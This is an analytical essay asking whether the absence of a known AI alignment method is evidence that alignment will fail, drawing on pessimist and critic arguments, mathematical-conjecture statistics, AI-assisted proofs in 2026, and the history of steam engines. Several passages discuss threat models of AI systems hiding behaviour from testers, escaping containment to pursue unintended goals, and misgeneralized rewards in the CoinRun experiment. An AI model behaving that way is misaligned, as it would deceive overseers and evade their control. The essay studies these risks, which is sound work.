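# Whether the lack of a known alignment solution is evidence that alignment will fail

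## The inference from "no known solution" to "probable failure"

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend, including in situations they cannot check. Much of the worry about it concerns superintelligence, a type of AI that does not exist yet and would be much more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Several companies are trying to build one. According to *The simple case for AI catastrophe in four steps* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta AI have all named human-level or superhuman AI as their goal.

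Nobody has a method known to make a superintelligence safe. Some writers infer that a superintelligence built soon would probably be unsafe, and the most pessimistic of them expect it to kill everyone. Others accept the premise but reject the conclusion. Much of the case for halting work on superintelligence depends on whether this inference is sound. The question is older and broader than AI, since people have often gone ahead with things that nobody could prove would work, with widely varying results.

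### What counts as a known solution

Alignment is a separate problem from making an AI capable because developers train modern AI systems rather than writing out their behaviour line by line. Holden Karnofsky describes this training in *High-level hopes for AI alignment* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes. The system attempts a task, receives encouragement or discouragement depending on the result, and adjusts the connections in its network of artificial neurons, repeating this until it is good at the task. The developers then have a system that performs well, but they can say little about how it does so or what it would do in other situations.

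Testing the finished system is of limited help, and Karnofsky gives four reasons. First, an AI that behaves well in a test may only be good at hiding what it does, as Lance Armstrong was when he passed for an unusually clean cyclist while running a sophisticated doping operation. Second, developers may be unable to find out how an AI would behave if it could take control until it can, just as King Lear could not find out how his daughters would treat him once they had power until he had given it to them. Third, the AI systems of 2022 were too weak to deceive or manipulate people in the ways that worried him, so he compared studying them to studying human medicine on lab mice alone. Fourth, a system far beyond human ability would be as unfamiliar as visitors from another planet.

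These difficulties affect what "known" can mean. The strictest standard is a mathematical proof that the system will behave as intended. A looser standard is that the method has worked in tests on the system itself, or on systems similar enough for the result to carry over. The loosest is that informed people have good reason, from theory or from tests on other systems, to expect the method to work even though nobody has tried it on the real system. A method that meets even the loosest standard counts as a known solution.

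Either side could easily win the argument by switching between these standards. Almost nothing in engineering is proven to work, so the lack of a proof is weak evidence that alignment will fail. But the best-known pessimist, Eliezer Yudkowsky, does not ask for proof. His *AGI Ruin* (2022) gives some forty reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with at least the general abilities of a human being, would kill everyone. In the May 2025 revision published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, he says he would accept a powerful AGI without certainty that it is safe, as long as it had a less than fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He argues that nobody is justified in expecting even that.

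Many of Yudkowsky's critics grant the premise in this weak sense. In the discussion under *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026*, an April 2026 re-examination of his essay, one commenter claims that nobody knows what preferences current AI systems have and that developers have no reliable way of steering which preferences go in. The other person in the exchange does not dispute either claim. He disputes Yudkowsky's further contention that a special theoretical barrier stands in the way of giving an AI goals about the real world and not merely about its own inputs. People who share the premise can therefore still disagree widely about how hard the problem is.

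### Writers who draw the inference, and one who refuses it

The most prominent statement of this inference is in Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They claim that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "based on anything remotely like the present understanding of AI", then everyone on Earth will die. This claim is conditional on the present state of knowledge, so it would no longer apply if understanding improved enough. They add that the situation is not hopeless, since people can still decline to build superintelligence. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die*, from the University of Texas at Austin, summarizes the book's argument by saying that the two concluded that we do not really know how to ensure alignment, "and therefore" everyone dies.

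The inference from "no known solution" to "probable failure" needs further premises, which the book supplies. According to *IABIED Book Review*, a long forum review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the argument depends on the beliefs that human values are a tiny target among all possible goals, that current training aims badly, and that alignment shares the awkward features of the hardest engineering projects. A small target and poor aim together make a hit unlikely. The reviewer compares this to a lottery, where someone who doesn't know the winning number can still be very sure they don't hold it. The confidence that alignment will fail comes from these assumed odds, and not knowing a solution would not be enough to produce it.

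In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky instead treats the missing solution as a sign that humanity is not handling the problem as a civilisation about to solve it would. He writes that surviving worlds have a written plan for surviving, and had one decades ago, but that he can immediately point to large holes in every candidate plan ours has. The argument depends on the claim that successful efforts have plans well in advance. He supports that claim by describing what better worlds would look like, without historical examples.

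The most systematic version is a report by Gillen and Barnett (2024), *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes of training powerful AI*. Their argument does not require a superintelligence. It starts from AI systems that can do large-scale new science, on the order of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer, and runs as follows:

1. People can describe such a task only by its outcome, because nobody knows the steps in advance, and the obstacles along the way are new and varied.
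2. An AI that can do the task must therefore choose its actions by their results and keep finding new routes to the goal when one is blocked.
3. It must also learn new facts and skills as it goes, so that the system at the end of the project differs from the one that its developers tested at the start.
4. Developers train AI on its outward behaviour, and many different goals fit the same behaviour. The goal that the system ends up with is, by default, an unintended one.
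5. People would struggle to supervise or contain such a system while still getting useful work out of it, and it would probably escape and pursue its own ends.

Gillen and Barnett also argue that having AI systems do the alignment research would not avoid the problem. They think useful alignment research is itself hard, novel science, so an AI that could do it would already be of the dangerous kind. They claim that an aligned powerful AI is unlikely with current methods, not that it is impossible, and they think some sections probably contain mistakes, possibly ones that would dramatically change the conclusion. The inference depends most on the fourth step, the claim that training leaves the AI's goal undetermined. That claim is what makes "without fundamental advances", which is the same premise as "no known solution", a reason to predict failure. A reader who doubted it could accept the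 rest of the argument and remain unconvinced.

Karnofsky disagrees with those who say that we "haven't figured out how to align an AI" and so, if powerful AI comes soon, "we're doomed". He thinks a catastrophe is likely unless developers take specific countermeasures, but he names some that might work. Researchers might learn to read the internal workings of an AI and detect deception there, which he calls digital neuroscience. Developers might keep their systems limited, for instance to short-term aims or narrow skills, and use them to study how to make stronger ones safe. Or they might set AI systems to criticise and audit one another. He put the chance of getting basic "mind-reading" of AI at around fifty-fifty if powerful AI was less than a decade away, and he expects researchers to have ideas that nobody has had yet. Because he cannot say how the hopes and the difficulties balance, he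 has little sympathy for anyone who puts the odds of an AI takeover under 10% or over 90%.

Karnofsky's position shows that the premise "no known solution" is ambiguous. It is true both of a field with no ideas and of a field with several untested ones, and the second is clearly better off. How much better off depends on whether the untested ideas are likely to fail together. He fears they might, if AI systems became very powerful very quickly and methods that had worked on weaker systems stopped working without anyone noticing.

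*Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well*, another forum essay, gives a pessimist's reply to the appeal to uncertainty. It divides undertakings into two kinds. In a default-success undertaking, such as a commercial flight, several independent things have to go wrong at once to cause a disaster. In a default-failure undertaking, such as running a new computer program for the first time, there are usually several faults, and any one of them is enough to cause failure. The essay argues that ignorance is no great worry in the first kind but is bad news in the second, like learning that a company's security engineers did not understand their own system. It gives the example of someone whose model of AI implies a 99% chance of disaster, and who lowers the estimate to 90% to allow for the model being wrong.

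This is a fair correction to anyone who thinks uncertainty always pulls an estimate toward the middle, but it does not show which kind of undertaking superintelligence is. Commenters on the essay made this objection, saying they could not see how to conclude that failure is the default without a model of the danger, and that model is what the two sides dispute. The author agreed that the post alone should not persuade a sceptic.

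### Three arguments that share the premise

People who say "nobody knows how to do this safely" may be making any of three arguments, and evidence for one does not automatically support the others.

**The engineering version** holds that something nobody knows how to design will not work. Yudkowsky and Soares titled their eleventh chapter ["An Alchemy, Not a Science"], and in *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, part of the book's online supplement, they compare today's alignment plans to those of alchemists in the year 1100. Half a dozen alchemists might offer half a dozen plans for turning lead into gold, but all the plans would fail because the alchemists shared the same ignorance. The comparison is a little unfair, because chemistry offers no way to turn lead into gold. The alchemists would have failed even with an excellent theory of chemistry, whereas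 Yudkowsky himself thinks alignment is possible in principle.

Their other example is closer. OceanGate's submersible Titan carried paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic. The company fitted its carbon-fibre hull with sensors and presented them as its answer to people who warned that the hull would fail. In July 2022, after passengers heard a loud bang, the sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at the company recognised an emergency, because nobody understood such hulls well enough to know which readings were dangerous. Titan made a few more deep dives without trouble before it imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard. The case supports Yudkowsky and Soares's point that warnings are useless if nobody can interpret them. It also shows that a badly understood machine can work for a while.

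The strongest objection to the engineering version is that developers do not assemble AI systems blindly. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares the book's reasoning with the creationist claim that evolution could no more produce a protein than a tornado could assemble a Boeing 747. Both arguments treat the outcome as a random draw from possibilities that are nearly all bad. Neither evolution nor training is a random draw, and training starts from human-made data and from earlier systems whose properties people can study. Gyges concludes that incremental work is unlikely to go suddenly wrong unless researchers have badly misjudged the size of a step or their understanding of what they already have. That is a large exception, because Yudkowsky and Soares allege that researchers lack this understanding.

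The history of AI also counts in Gyges's favour. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* describes how AI researchers once sought a working theory of cognition, failed to find it, and gave way to engineers who train enormous networks on enormous amounts of data. The essay presents this history as a cause for alarm, but the history also shows that people could build capable AI without the theory of minds that many had thought necessary, so some goals can be reached without the theory they seem to require.

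However, training selects only for what it rewards. *IABIED Book Review* describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for reaching a coin in the game CoinRun and always placed the coin at the end of the level. When they moved the coin to random positions, the AI still ran to the end and rarely collected the coin. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward during training, so nothing had favoured the intended goal. This suggests that the engineering version is weak for any property that shows up in the score, and much stronger for a property that shows up only later. It is unclear how far a result from CoinRun applies to a superintelligence. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of the book, argues that predictions about future systems are credible only if they follow from a theory with evidence behind it, and that such a theory should make testable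 predictions about today's systems.

**The search version** of the inference is that capable people have looked for a solution and not found one, so the problem must be hard and will probably not be solved in time. For example, Yudkowsky reports that researchers at MIRI tried and failed to find a consistent formal description of an agent that accepts being switched off but does not try to bring about its own shutdown.

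A failed search is informative only if the search was thorough, and the pessimists' own complaints suggest that this one was not. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* estimated that plausibly 100,000 researchers worldwide were improving the abilities of machine learning systems, while about 300 were working on alignment and hardly any of those were attacking the core difficulty. If that is right, the lack of a result is stronger evidence of too little effort than of a hard problem. The numbers have since changed, but the same reasoning applies at any headcount. *AI Alignment Is Turning from Alchemy Into Chemistry* observes that fields commonly begin as speculation and become respectable later, so a lack of meaningful results so far does not doom a field.

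An analogy of Yudkowsky's is also evidence against a strong reading of the search version. He notes that for decades most neural networks used a complicated and fragile component, the sigmoid function, until researchers switched to a very simple one that worked much better, the ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. He imagines a textbook from a hundred years in the future and thinks that with its simple, robust ideas people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. So a simple solution can go unfound for a long time. The failure to find one does support a more modest forecast, that the solution may well not turn up by a particular date.

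**The rule of action** is that nobody should build what nobody has shown to be safe. It doesn't predict failure. In January 2018 David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, refused to authorise dives with people aboard Titan until someone had scanned its hull for flaws. He also thought the design unsafe, but his refusal would have been reasonable without that belief, because it rested on the lack of a scan. Similarly, someone who put the risk from superintelligence at 5% could demand that companies wait, and so could Karnofsky, who considers odds from 10% to 90% reasonable.

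The rule that AI must be shown to be safe is attractive partly because it requires so little evidence, so people should not count agreement with it as agreement with a forecast. Yudkowsky's claim is clearly a forecast. He would settle for slightly less than even odds of a billion deaths, so he is not applying a rule that requires a demonstration of safety, and he thinks alignment will fail.

### Five questions for each case

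Seven undertakings in which people lacked a proven method can be used to test this inference: mathematical conjectures, steam engines, rockets and space probes, nuclear reactors, image classifiers, instruction-following language models, and the AI agents of 2025 and 2026. It is easy to choose cases that support a preferred conclusion, as the example of the alchemists shows. Asking the same five questions about every case makes that harder.

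1. **How often does the thing fail when people build it without a solution?** This is the dispute between default success and default failure, and a count of actual outcomes is better evidence than an impression of how difficult the work looks. The count also has to specify what failure means. An AI that gives a wrong answer and an AI that seizes power have both failed, and the frequency of one says little about the frequency of the other.

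2. **How hard had people searched?** The search version needs to know how many people had looked, for how long, and whether they would have recognised a solution. Yudkowsky doubts this last point in particular: he thinks that the field of AI safety cannot tell real progress from noise, and that a billion dollars would mostly buy more noise.

3. **Could people see the failures and survive them?** Trial and error means improving a system by using it, watching it fail and correcting it. It can make up for a great deal of ignorance, but only when someone notices the failure and is in a position to try again. Most of Yudkowsky's pessimism rests on the claim that alignment has a first critical try, a first time that a system is powerful enough for a failure to be beyond undoing.

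4. **Did people have to understand the solution, or only find it?** A design theory is an understanding that lets engineers predict, before they build, whether something will work. Some problems seem to require one. For others a recipe is enough, and people can discover the recipe by experiment and explain it decades later, or never. The engineering version is at its strongest where a design theory is indispensable.

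5. **Did people build the thing anyway?** Where they held back, a missing solution led to no accident, and the case may look safer than the technology was. Where they went ahead, their reasons matter as well as the result, because a builder who had partial evidence of safety was in a different position from one who had none and hoped for the best.

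## Open conjectures in mathematics: what a failed search shows

A mathematical conjecture is a precise statement that somebody thinks is true and nobody has proved. Mathematicians record when they pose and settle conjectures, so mathematics is one of the few fields in which people can measure how long problems usually stay unsolved. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal measured this for conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, published the study in April 2020. The group had collected the conjectures in 2014, with the dates they were proposed and resolved, and updated the list in 2020.

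### How long conjectures stay open

Many conjectures on the list were still open, so their full waiting times were unknown. Leaving them out would make the typical waiting time look shorter than it is. Bergal used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which is standard in medical studies where some patients are still alive when the study ends. It counts each open conjecture up to its present age and then drops it. For each age, the estimator takes the conjectures still open just before that age and calculates the share that remained open afterwards. Multiplying these shares together gives a survival curve, the fraction of conjectures still open after any given number of years.

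The share of conjectures still open falls roughly exponentially, with a half-life of 117 years, which Bergal rounds to about 100. With the rounded figure, half of the conjectures are still open after one century and a quarter after two, and the chance that mathematicians settle a given conjecture within *t* years is 1 − 2^(−*t*/100).

Hisano and Sornette (2012) had earlier studied their own dataset in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*. They could not reject an exponential distribution with a rate of 0.01 a year, which means an average wait of 100 years. At that rate, half of all conjectures would be proved within about 69 years, a little faster than a half-life of 100 years. The average wait is longer than the half-life because a few very long waits pull it up.

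| Assumption | Settled within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life of 100 years (Bergal, rounded) | 3% | 7% | 13% |
| Half-life of 117 years (Bergal, fitted) | 3% | 6% | 11% |
| Rate of 0.01 a year (Hisano and Sornette) | 5% | 10% | 18% |

If alignment were like a famous conjecture, the lack of a known solution would seem a good reason to expect failure. Someone who needed the answer within twenty years would have less than a one in five chance of getting it.

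An exponential curve also implies that the years already spent on a problem do not change the remaining wait. With a half-life of 100 years, 93% of new conjectures are still open after ten years, and 93% of conjectures that have already survived a century are still open ten years later. The chance of a solution is about 0.7% each year, however old the problem is. So past failure to solve a conjecture would make a future solution neither more nor less likely.

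A constant rate is odd, because conjectures surely differ in difficulty. Mathematicians should settle the easy ones early and take longer over the rest. The constant rate suggests that something has offset this effect, and the obvious candidate is growth in the number of mathematicians. Hisano and Sornette themselves warn that the growth of the population, and arguably of the number of mathematicians, "essentially hides the true distribution", and that the data are too few and the process too changeable for a meaningful conclusion. The smooth curve is therefore poor evidence that failed searches are uninformative.

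Bergal lists further biases. People may better remember old conjectures that were solved, which would make waits look too short, or conjectures that were hard, which would make waits look too long. Very recently solved conjectures are probably overrepresented, and there are few data points for the latter hundred years.

The time from conjecture to proof varies widely. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists conjectures proved since 1960, with dates that imply a wait of 8 years for the Adams conjecture, 24 for the Weil conjectures, 60 for the Burnside conjecture and 78 for the Heawood conjecture. Because the list leaves out conjectures that are still open, its average wait would be too low.

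Bergal suggests using the curve for AI only to the extent that open theoretical problems in AI resemble mathematical ones. Some do. For example, MIRI's unsuccessful attempt to describe an agent that accepts being switched off was a search for a consistent formal definition, much like ordinary mathematics. But alignment as a whole is not a single statement that is either true or false. Any method that worked well enough would solve it, and there might be several. Also, the conjectures on Wikipedia are listed there partly because people tried and failed to resolve them, and nobody knows whether alignment is similarly hard.

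### The No Alternatives Argument

Philosophers have worked out when a failed search counts as evidence, though for a different purpose. Physicists are often confident in theories that no present experiment can test, string theory being the usual example. Part of their confidence comes from having looked hard for a rival theory without finding one. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, asked whether this can be a good reason. They used Bayesian probability, in which evidence supports a claim if learning the evidence should raise one's confidence in the claim. Their model has four variables:

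- *T* is the proposition that the theory, H, is empirically adequate, meaning consistent with all past and future observations.
- *F* is the proposition that scientists have not found an alternative to H that meets the same theoretical constraints, explains the same data and predicts the outcomes of the relevant experiments.
- *Y* is the number of such alternatives that exist, whether or not anyone has found them.
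- *D* is the difficulty of finding one. It covers how hard the problem is, how clever the scientists are, and what computing, experiments and mathematics they have available.

They then make five assumptions:

1. A1: Once the number of alternatives is fixed, the failure to find one says nothing further about whether H is adequate.
2. A2: The difficulty *D* and the number of alternatives *Y* are independent of each other.
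3. A3: At a given difficulty, having more alternatives never makes failure more likely. With a given number of alternatives, greater difficulty never makes failure less likely.
4. A4: Having more alternatives never makes it more likely that scientists have already hit on an adequate theory.
5. A5: There are at least two numbers of alternatives, both of them possible, for which the smaller number makes H strictly more likely to be adequate and, at some level of difficulty, makes failure strictly more likely.

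The theorem is that under these assumptions *P*(*T* | *F*) > *P*(*T*), so the failed search supports H. The proof compares the probability that *T* and *F* are both true with what it would be if they were independent. The difference is a sum over pairs of possible numbers of alternatives, *i* and *k*. Each term multiplies the gap between *i* and *k* in how likely H is to be adequate by the gap in how likely the search is to fail. Both gaps are zero or positive if *i* is smaller than *k*, and zero or negative if *i* is larger, so their product is never negative. A5 ensures that at least one term is positive. A second theorem extends the result to people who think there may be infinitely many alternatives but are not certain of it.

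Dawid and colleagues warn that a failed search also raises the probability that the problem is difficult, possibly by more than it raises the probability of H. Physicists may lack a rival to string theory because rivals are too hard for them to find, in which case the lack of competitors is little reason to believe the theory. The theorem alone therefore does not show that the argument is strong in any particular case.

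The warning affects alignment differently. Suppose we replace "alternatives to H" with "methods that would align a superintelligence", and nobody has found one. The failed search then supports both the view that few such methods exist and the view that they are hard to find. A defender of H needs the alternatives to be few, so the possibility that they are just hard to find undermines the case. Someone who predicts that alignment will fail can use either explanation, because a method can't prevent that failure if nobody can find it in time.

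The alignment version is weaker if the search could have failed even though good methods exist and are not especially hard to find. Perhaps few people have looked, or they looked too early, before anyone had the right tools or the right systems to study. Dawid and colleagues include all of these factors in *D*, along with the difficulty of the problem itself. Anyone who applies their argument to alignment has to separate them, since people can add effort and wait for better tools but cannot change how hard the problem is.

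The theorem's assumption A2 looks doubtful, because a problem with many solutions is usually easier to solve, but Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, proved a more general version without it. van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.’s [2015] no alternatives argument*, objected that the proof begs the question against empiricists, since it can only convince people who already accept that a theory can gain support without direct evidence. This objection matters less for alignment, because the conclusion there is about how hard a search is, and past searches are ordinary evidence of that.

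*On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument* (2018) contains the most relevant criticism. In the Bayesian framework, any rise in probability counts as support, even a rise from 50% to 50.001%. The theorem therefore guarantees that the failed search provides some support, but not that the support is more than negligible. The same is true of alignment, so the useful question is how much the lack of a known solution raises the probability of failure.

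### How much a failed search should move an estimate

A failed search is stronger evidence that a problem is hard if the search was thorough. Suppose that a problem is equally likely to be easy, medium or hard, and that a thorough search would miss the solution with probability 0.2 if the problem is easy, 0.7 if it is medium and 0.98 if it is hard. For a slight search, the probabilities are 0.8, 0.95 and 1. Bayes' theorem multiplies each starting probability by the chance of a miss, then scales the results to add up to one. A failed thorough search therefore raises the probability that the problem is hard from 33% to 0.98 / (0.2 + 0.7 + 0.98), or 52%. A failed slight search raises it only to 1 / (0.8 + 0.95 + 1), or 36%.

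| | Before any search | After a thorough search fails | After a slight search fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 33% | 11% | 29% |
| Medium | 33% | 37% | 35% |
| Hard | 33% | 52% | 36% |
| Chance that a thorough search would succeed next | 37% | 21% | 34% |

The last row depends on the assumption that the next search does not merely repeat the mistakes of the previous one. The failure of a thorough search cuts the chance of success nearly in half. The failure of a slight search leaves it almost unchanged, so someone who despairs because of a slight search is mostly relying on what they already believed. Optimists can't draw much support from a slight search either. Someone who began with an 80% probability that alignment is hard, and split the rest evenly between easy and medium, would be at 82% after the slight search. They could fairly say that the small size of the field is no reason to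 worry less.

The numbers are invented, and one of them may overstate how reliably searchers find easy solutions. If a thorough search missed half of the easy solutions and 80% of the medium ones, its failure would raise the probability of "hard" only to 43%. Mathematics has recently provided some evidence on how often good searchers overlook something easy.

### How thorough the search for alignment has been

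About 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety research in 2025, roughly twice as many as in 2022. Another 500 or so worked on policy, governance and advocacy. The oldest dedicated organisation, now called MIRI, dates from 2000. Growth has averaged about 21% a year since 2010, but it was slow until 2020 and faster afterwards.

These figures cover the staff of organisations that say they work on AI safety. They omit many university researchers and probably many people in China. The omission may be large, since only about 150 of the roughly 950 safety papers counted for 2026 had a dedicated safety organisation or funder behind them. However, the field's boundary is unclear, and a language model sorted the papers by their titles and abstracts.

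If the technical workforce grew by 21% a year until it reached 600 in 2025, it had done roughly 3,000 person-years of work by then, half of it since about 2022. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* gives 100,000 as a plausible number of people improving machine learning systems, and that many people would do the same amount of work in eleven days. Even if the true total is several times larger, it is small for a problem that people describe as deciding the future of humanity.

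Most of this work is also not a search for a way to align a superintelligence. The largest categories are interpretability (reading the internal workings of a network), the safety of present language models, and a miscellaneous group. Agent foundations, the theoretical study of how an ideal goal-directed system would reason, had about eight full-time researchers in 2025, after MIRI moved from research to advocacy. The search for a way to align a superintelligence has been closer to the slight search in the example than to the thorough one.

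The other innocent explanation, that the search began too early, is harder to assess. Nobody can run experiments on a superintelligence yet, so researchers may have failed partly because they had nothing suitable to study. This is comforting only if superintelligences, or systems close to them, will exist for a while before they become dangerous. People who think alignment must work on the first critical try doubt that this period will be long enough to be useful. The pessimists' forecast depends on a deadline, so a problem that is too hard only for now is as bad as one that is always too hard if nobody can solve it before somebody builds a superintelligence.

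### The conjectures that AI settled in 2026

The survival curve assumes that the future will resemble the past, and that assumption failed in 2026. Much of the early progress by language models came on problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left thousands of them when he died in 1996. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, keeps a list of them online. Scientific American reported early in 2026 that language models had helped with these problems mostly through improved literature search, although in at least two cases a model had constructed an original proof.

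Some conjectures have been listed as open only because nobody had found the existing solution. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, a team led by Google DeepMind worked through 700 conjectures marked as open on Bloom's list, solving four and finding forgotten solutions to nine more. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, thought that he and a friend had used a model to solve another, until someone pointed out that Erdős himself had resolved it in 1977.

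In May an unreleased OpenAI model found a counterexample to Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly the same distance apart. Mathematicians had generally believed the conjecture, so those who tried to prove it had been searching for a proof that does not exist. In July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians had struggled with for more than half a century. Noga Alon of Princeton said that the conjecture had received considerable attention and that the proof was surprisingly short (Howlett, 2026, *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*). The same month an AI model resolved a problem that had troubled mathematicians since 1939 (Fortune, 2026).

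Alon's remark is relevant to the worked example. If many capable people can miss a short proof for fifty years, then even a thorough search often overlooks solutions that are not deep, and its failure is weaker evidence than it seems. A problem's reputation for difficulty may be part of the cause. Barreto found that GPT-5.2 made little progress on a problem when he told it that nobody knew the answer, so he learned to word his requests as if the problem were easier. Human mathematicians may also try less hard at problems they believe are hopeless, though the evidence for this is only suggestive.

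Informed people still expected the greatest problems to remain unsolved. In August The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* described the remaining Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, as being as far out of reach for AI as for humans. In September OpenAI released a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that on 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution to it. The same day Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

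With a half-life of 100 years, a conjecture that was open at the end of August had about a 1 in 400 chance of being solved by the end of the year. One such solution could be luck, but Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) counts the Riemann hypothesis as the latest of hundreds of long-standing problems that people had solved with AI since September. The old rate described mathematicians working with older tools, and it did not predict what would happen when the tools changed.

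It is unclear how far the change reaches. Another DeepMind team reported in May that its best agent had resolved only 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. These problems are mostly in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models do best, and they vary widely in difficulty. Bloom's list was also changing quickly before the recent models arrived. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems went from open to solved, some of them because people rediscovered old proofs. People were also still attempting the great problems. TechRadar's *Claude may have solved a $1 million math problem* reports that a human proof of the Riemann hypothesis, claimed to be free of AI, appeared within hours of Alpöge's, although several people have since found possible flaws in it.

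The change of tools is a reason to distrust any alignment forecast that extrapolates from decades of slow progress. It is also the basis for hoping that AI systems will do alignment research. But two features of mathematics made the speed possible, and alignment lacks at least one of them.

First, mathematicians can check an answer without trusting whoever produced it. Alpöge released his proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every logical step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Volunteers compiled the code and used two independent tools to confirm that it proved the formal statement experts had already vetted. They then ran the proof through several checkers written by different people, so mathematicians knew it was correct before they understood it. Alpöge's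 colleagues at Anthropic later cut it to about 76,000 lines, and Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that this version also passed.

Nobody could do the same for a proposed alignment method, because there is no agreed formal statement of what it would have to achieve. An AI system might produce hundreds of promising proposals, but people would still have to judge them by today's imperfect means. The new tools may help a great deal where researchers can turn part of the problem into a precise question, as MIRI tried to do.

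The second feature is that failure in mathematics does little harm. For generations, mathematicians have proved theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and if it turns out to be false, the worst outcome will be a large number of useless papers. A false proof embarrasses its author and wastes some of its readers' time, so people and machines can make thousands of attempts and keep the one that works. Alignment researchers can do this with weak systems, but the dispute is about whether they could do so with a superintelligence.

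Better tools may also shorten the time available to solve alignment. The AI systems that settled these conjectures came from companies that are trying to build superintelligence, and the same abilities may help them build it sooner. The tools could therefore make a solution much more likely within twenty years without making it more likely to arrive before it is needed.

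## Steam engines and boilers: use before theory, safety after accidents

Unlike a theorem, which needs a proof, a machine can work before anyone has a theory of it. Engineers used steam engines for more than a century before anyone could say what limited their efficiency, and they used boilers for even longer before anyone could calculate when one would burst. Poor understanding of engines wasted coal, and poor understanding of boilers killed thousands of people.

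### How engineers improved the engine

Thomas Savery patented the first commercial steam pump in 1698. It filled a vessel with steam and then cooled the steam, which left a partial vacuum that drew up water. Savery eventually gave up trying to correct the pump's various faults. Thomas Newcomen's later engine had a piston in a cylinder. Cold water condensed the steam inside, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down. By the 1720s engineers were building Newcomen engines to pump out the mines of Cornwall.

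These engines burned a great deal of coal, and two instrument makers tried to reduce the waste in different ways. John Smeaton built a model engine in 1765 and experimented on it, measuring its load and power and adjusting its seals and valves. The engine he designed for a Cornish mine in 1775 produced 72 horsepower, compared with 60 from its two predecessors together, and burned roughly 60% as much coal.

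James Watt began with a faulty model steam engine that Glasgow College had asked him to repair. He found that each stroke used several times as much steam as the cylinder could hold, because the cold water that condensed the steam also cooled the metal, and the next charge of steam had to heat it again. His friend Joseph Black had recently measured how much heat it takes to turn water into steam, which explained why condensing the steam took so much cold water. Using less water kept the cylinder hot, but some of the water then boiled again inside it and spoiled the vacuum. In 1765 Watt thought of condensing the steam in a separate vessel, so the cylinder could stay hot while the condenser stayed cold.

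James Watt had no theory of engines, but he had reliable facts about heat, and they helped him decide what to try. His case is evidence against some historians' claim that the steam engine did more for science than science did for the steam engine. *James Watt, Instrument Maker* (2021), an essay on the history of steam power, also disputes that claim.

A wrong theory could be worse than none. The Cornish engineer Arthur Woolf believed that steam at twenty pounds per square inch would expand to twenty times its volume before falling to atmospheric pressure, and steam at thirty pounds to thirty times. He therefore made the high-pressure cylinder of his two-cylinder engine far too small. When the engine failed, he kept the theory and searched for a piston leak that did not exist. According to *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* (2023), it took him years of trial and error to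 beat Watt's engine on efficiency. Engineers also neglected good practices they could not explain. Watt had written in 1769 that the cylinder must stay as hot as the steam entering it, yet builders insulated their cylinders only occasionally until the mid-nineteenth century.

Sadi Carnot, a French officer with an engineering education, published the missing theory in 1824. He reasoned that an engine gets work from heat passing from a hot body to a colder one, much as a water wheel gets work from falling water. To get more work, engineers should therefore waste as little of this flow as possible and widen the difference in temperature. Carnot wrongly thought of heat as a fluid, but his conclusion about temperature held up. His book had few readers. Émile Clapeyron put the theory into mathematical form in 1834, but engineers still saw no practical use for it.

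Engineers began using the theory only in the 1850s, after physicists had reconciled it with the view that heat is a form of energy. John Elder, an engine builder in contact with the theorists at Glasgow's university, then made a ship's engine that burned 25% less coal than comparable ones. By about 1890 the best marine engines needed around a fifth of the coal that Watt's engine had needed for the same power. This order of events fits AI researcher Yann LeCun's claim that artifacts generally come before the theory that explains them. The theory came 126 years after Savery's patent, and engineers took about thirty more years to use it.

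### How often boilers exploded

*Learning from Ignorance* (Thomson, 2013), a history of pressure vessel failures, attributes boiler explosions to misjudged metal strength, weak points around rivet holes, hidden cracks, corrosion, metal fatigue, bad repairs, and operators who raised the pressure to get more power. People made high-pressure boilers before they understood these causes. The US Congress considered barring high-pressure engines from steamboats in 1824, after an explosion in New York harbour killed 13 people. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, members of Congress had virtually no information about engines and boilers, and the proposal died.

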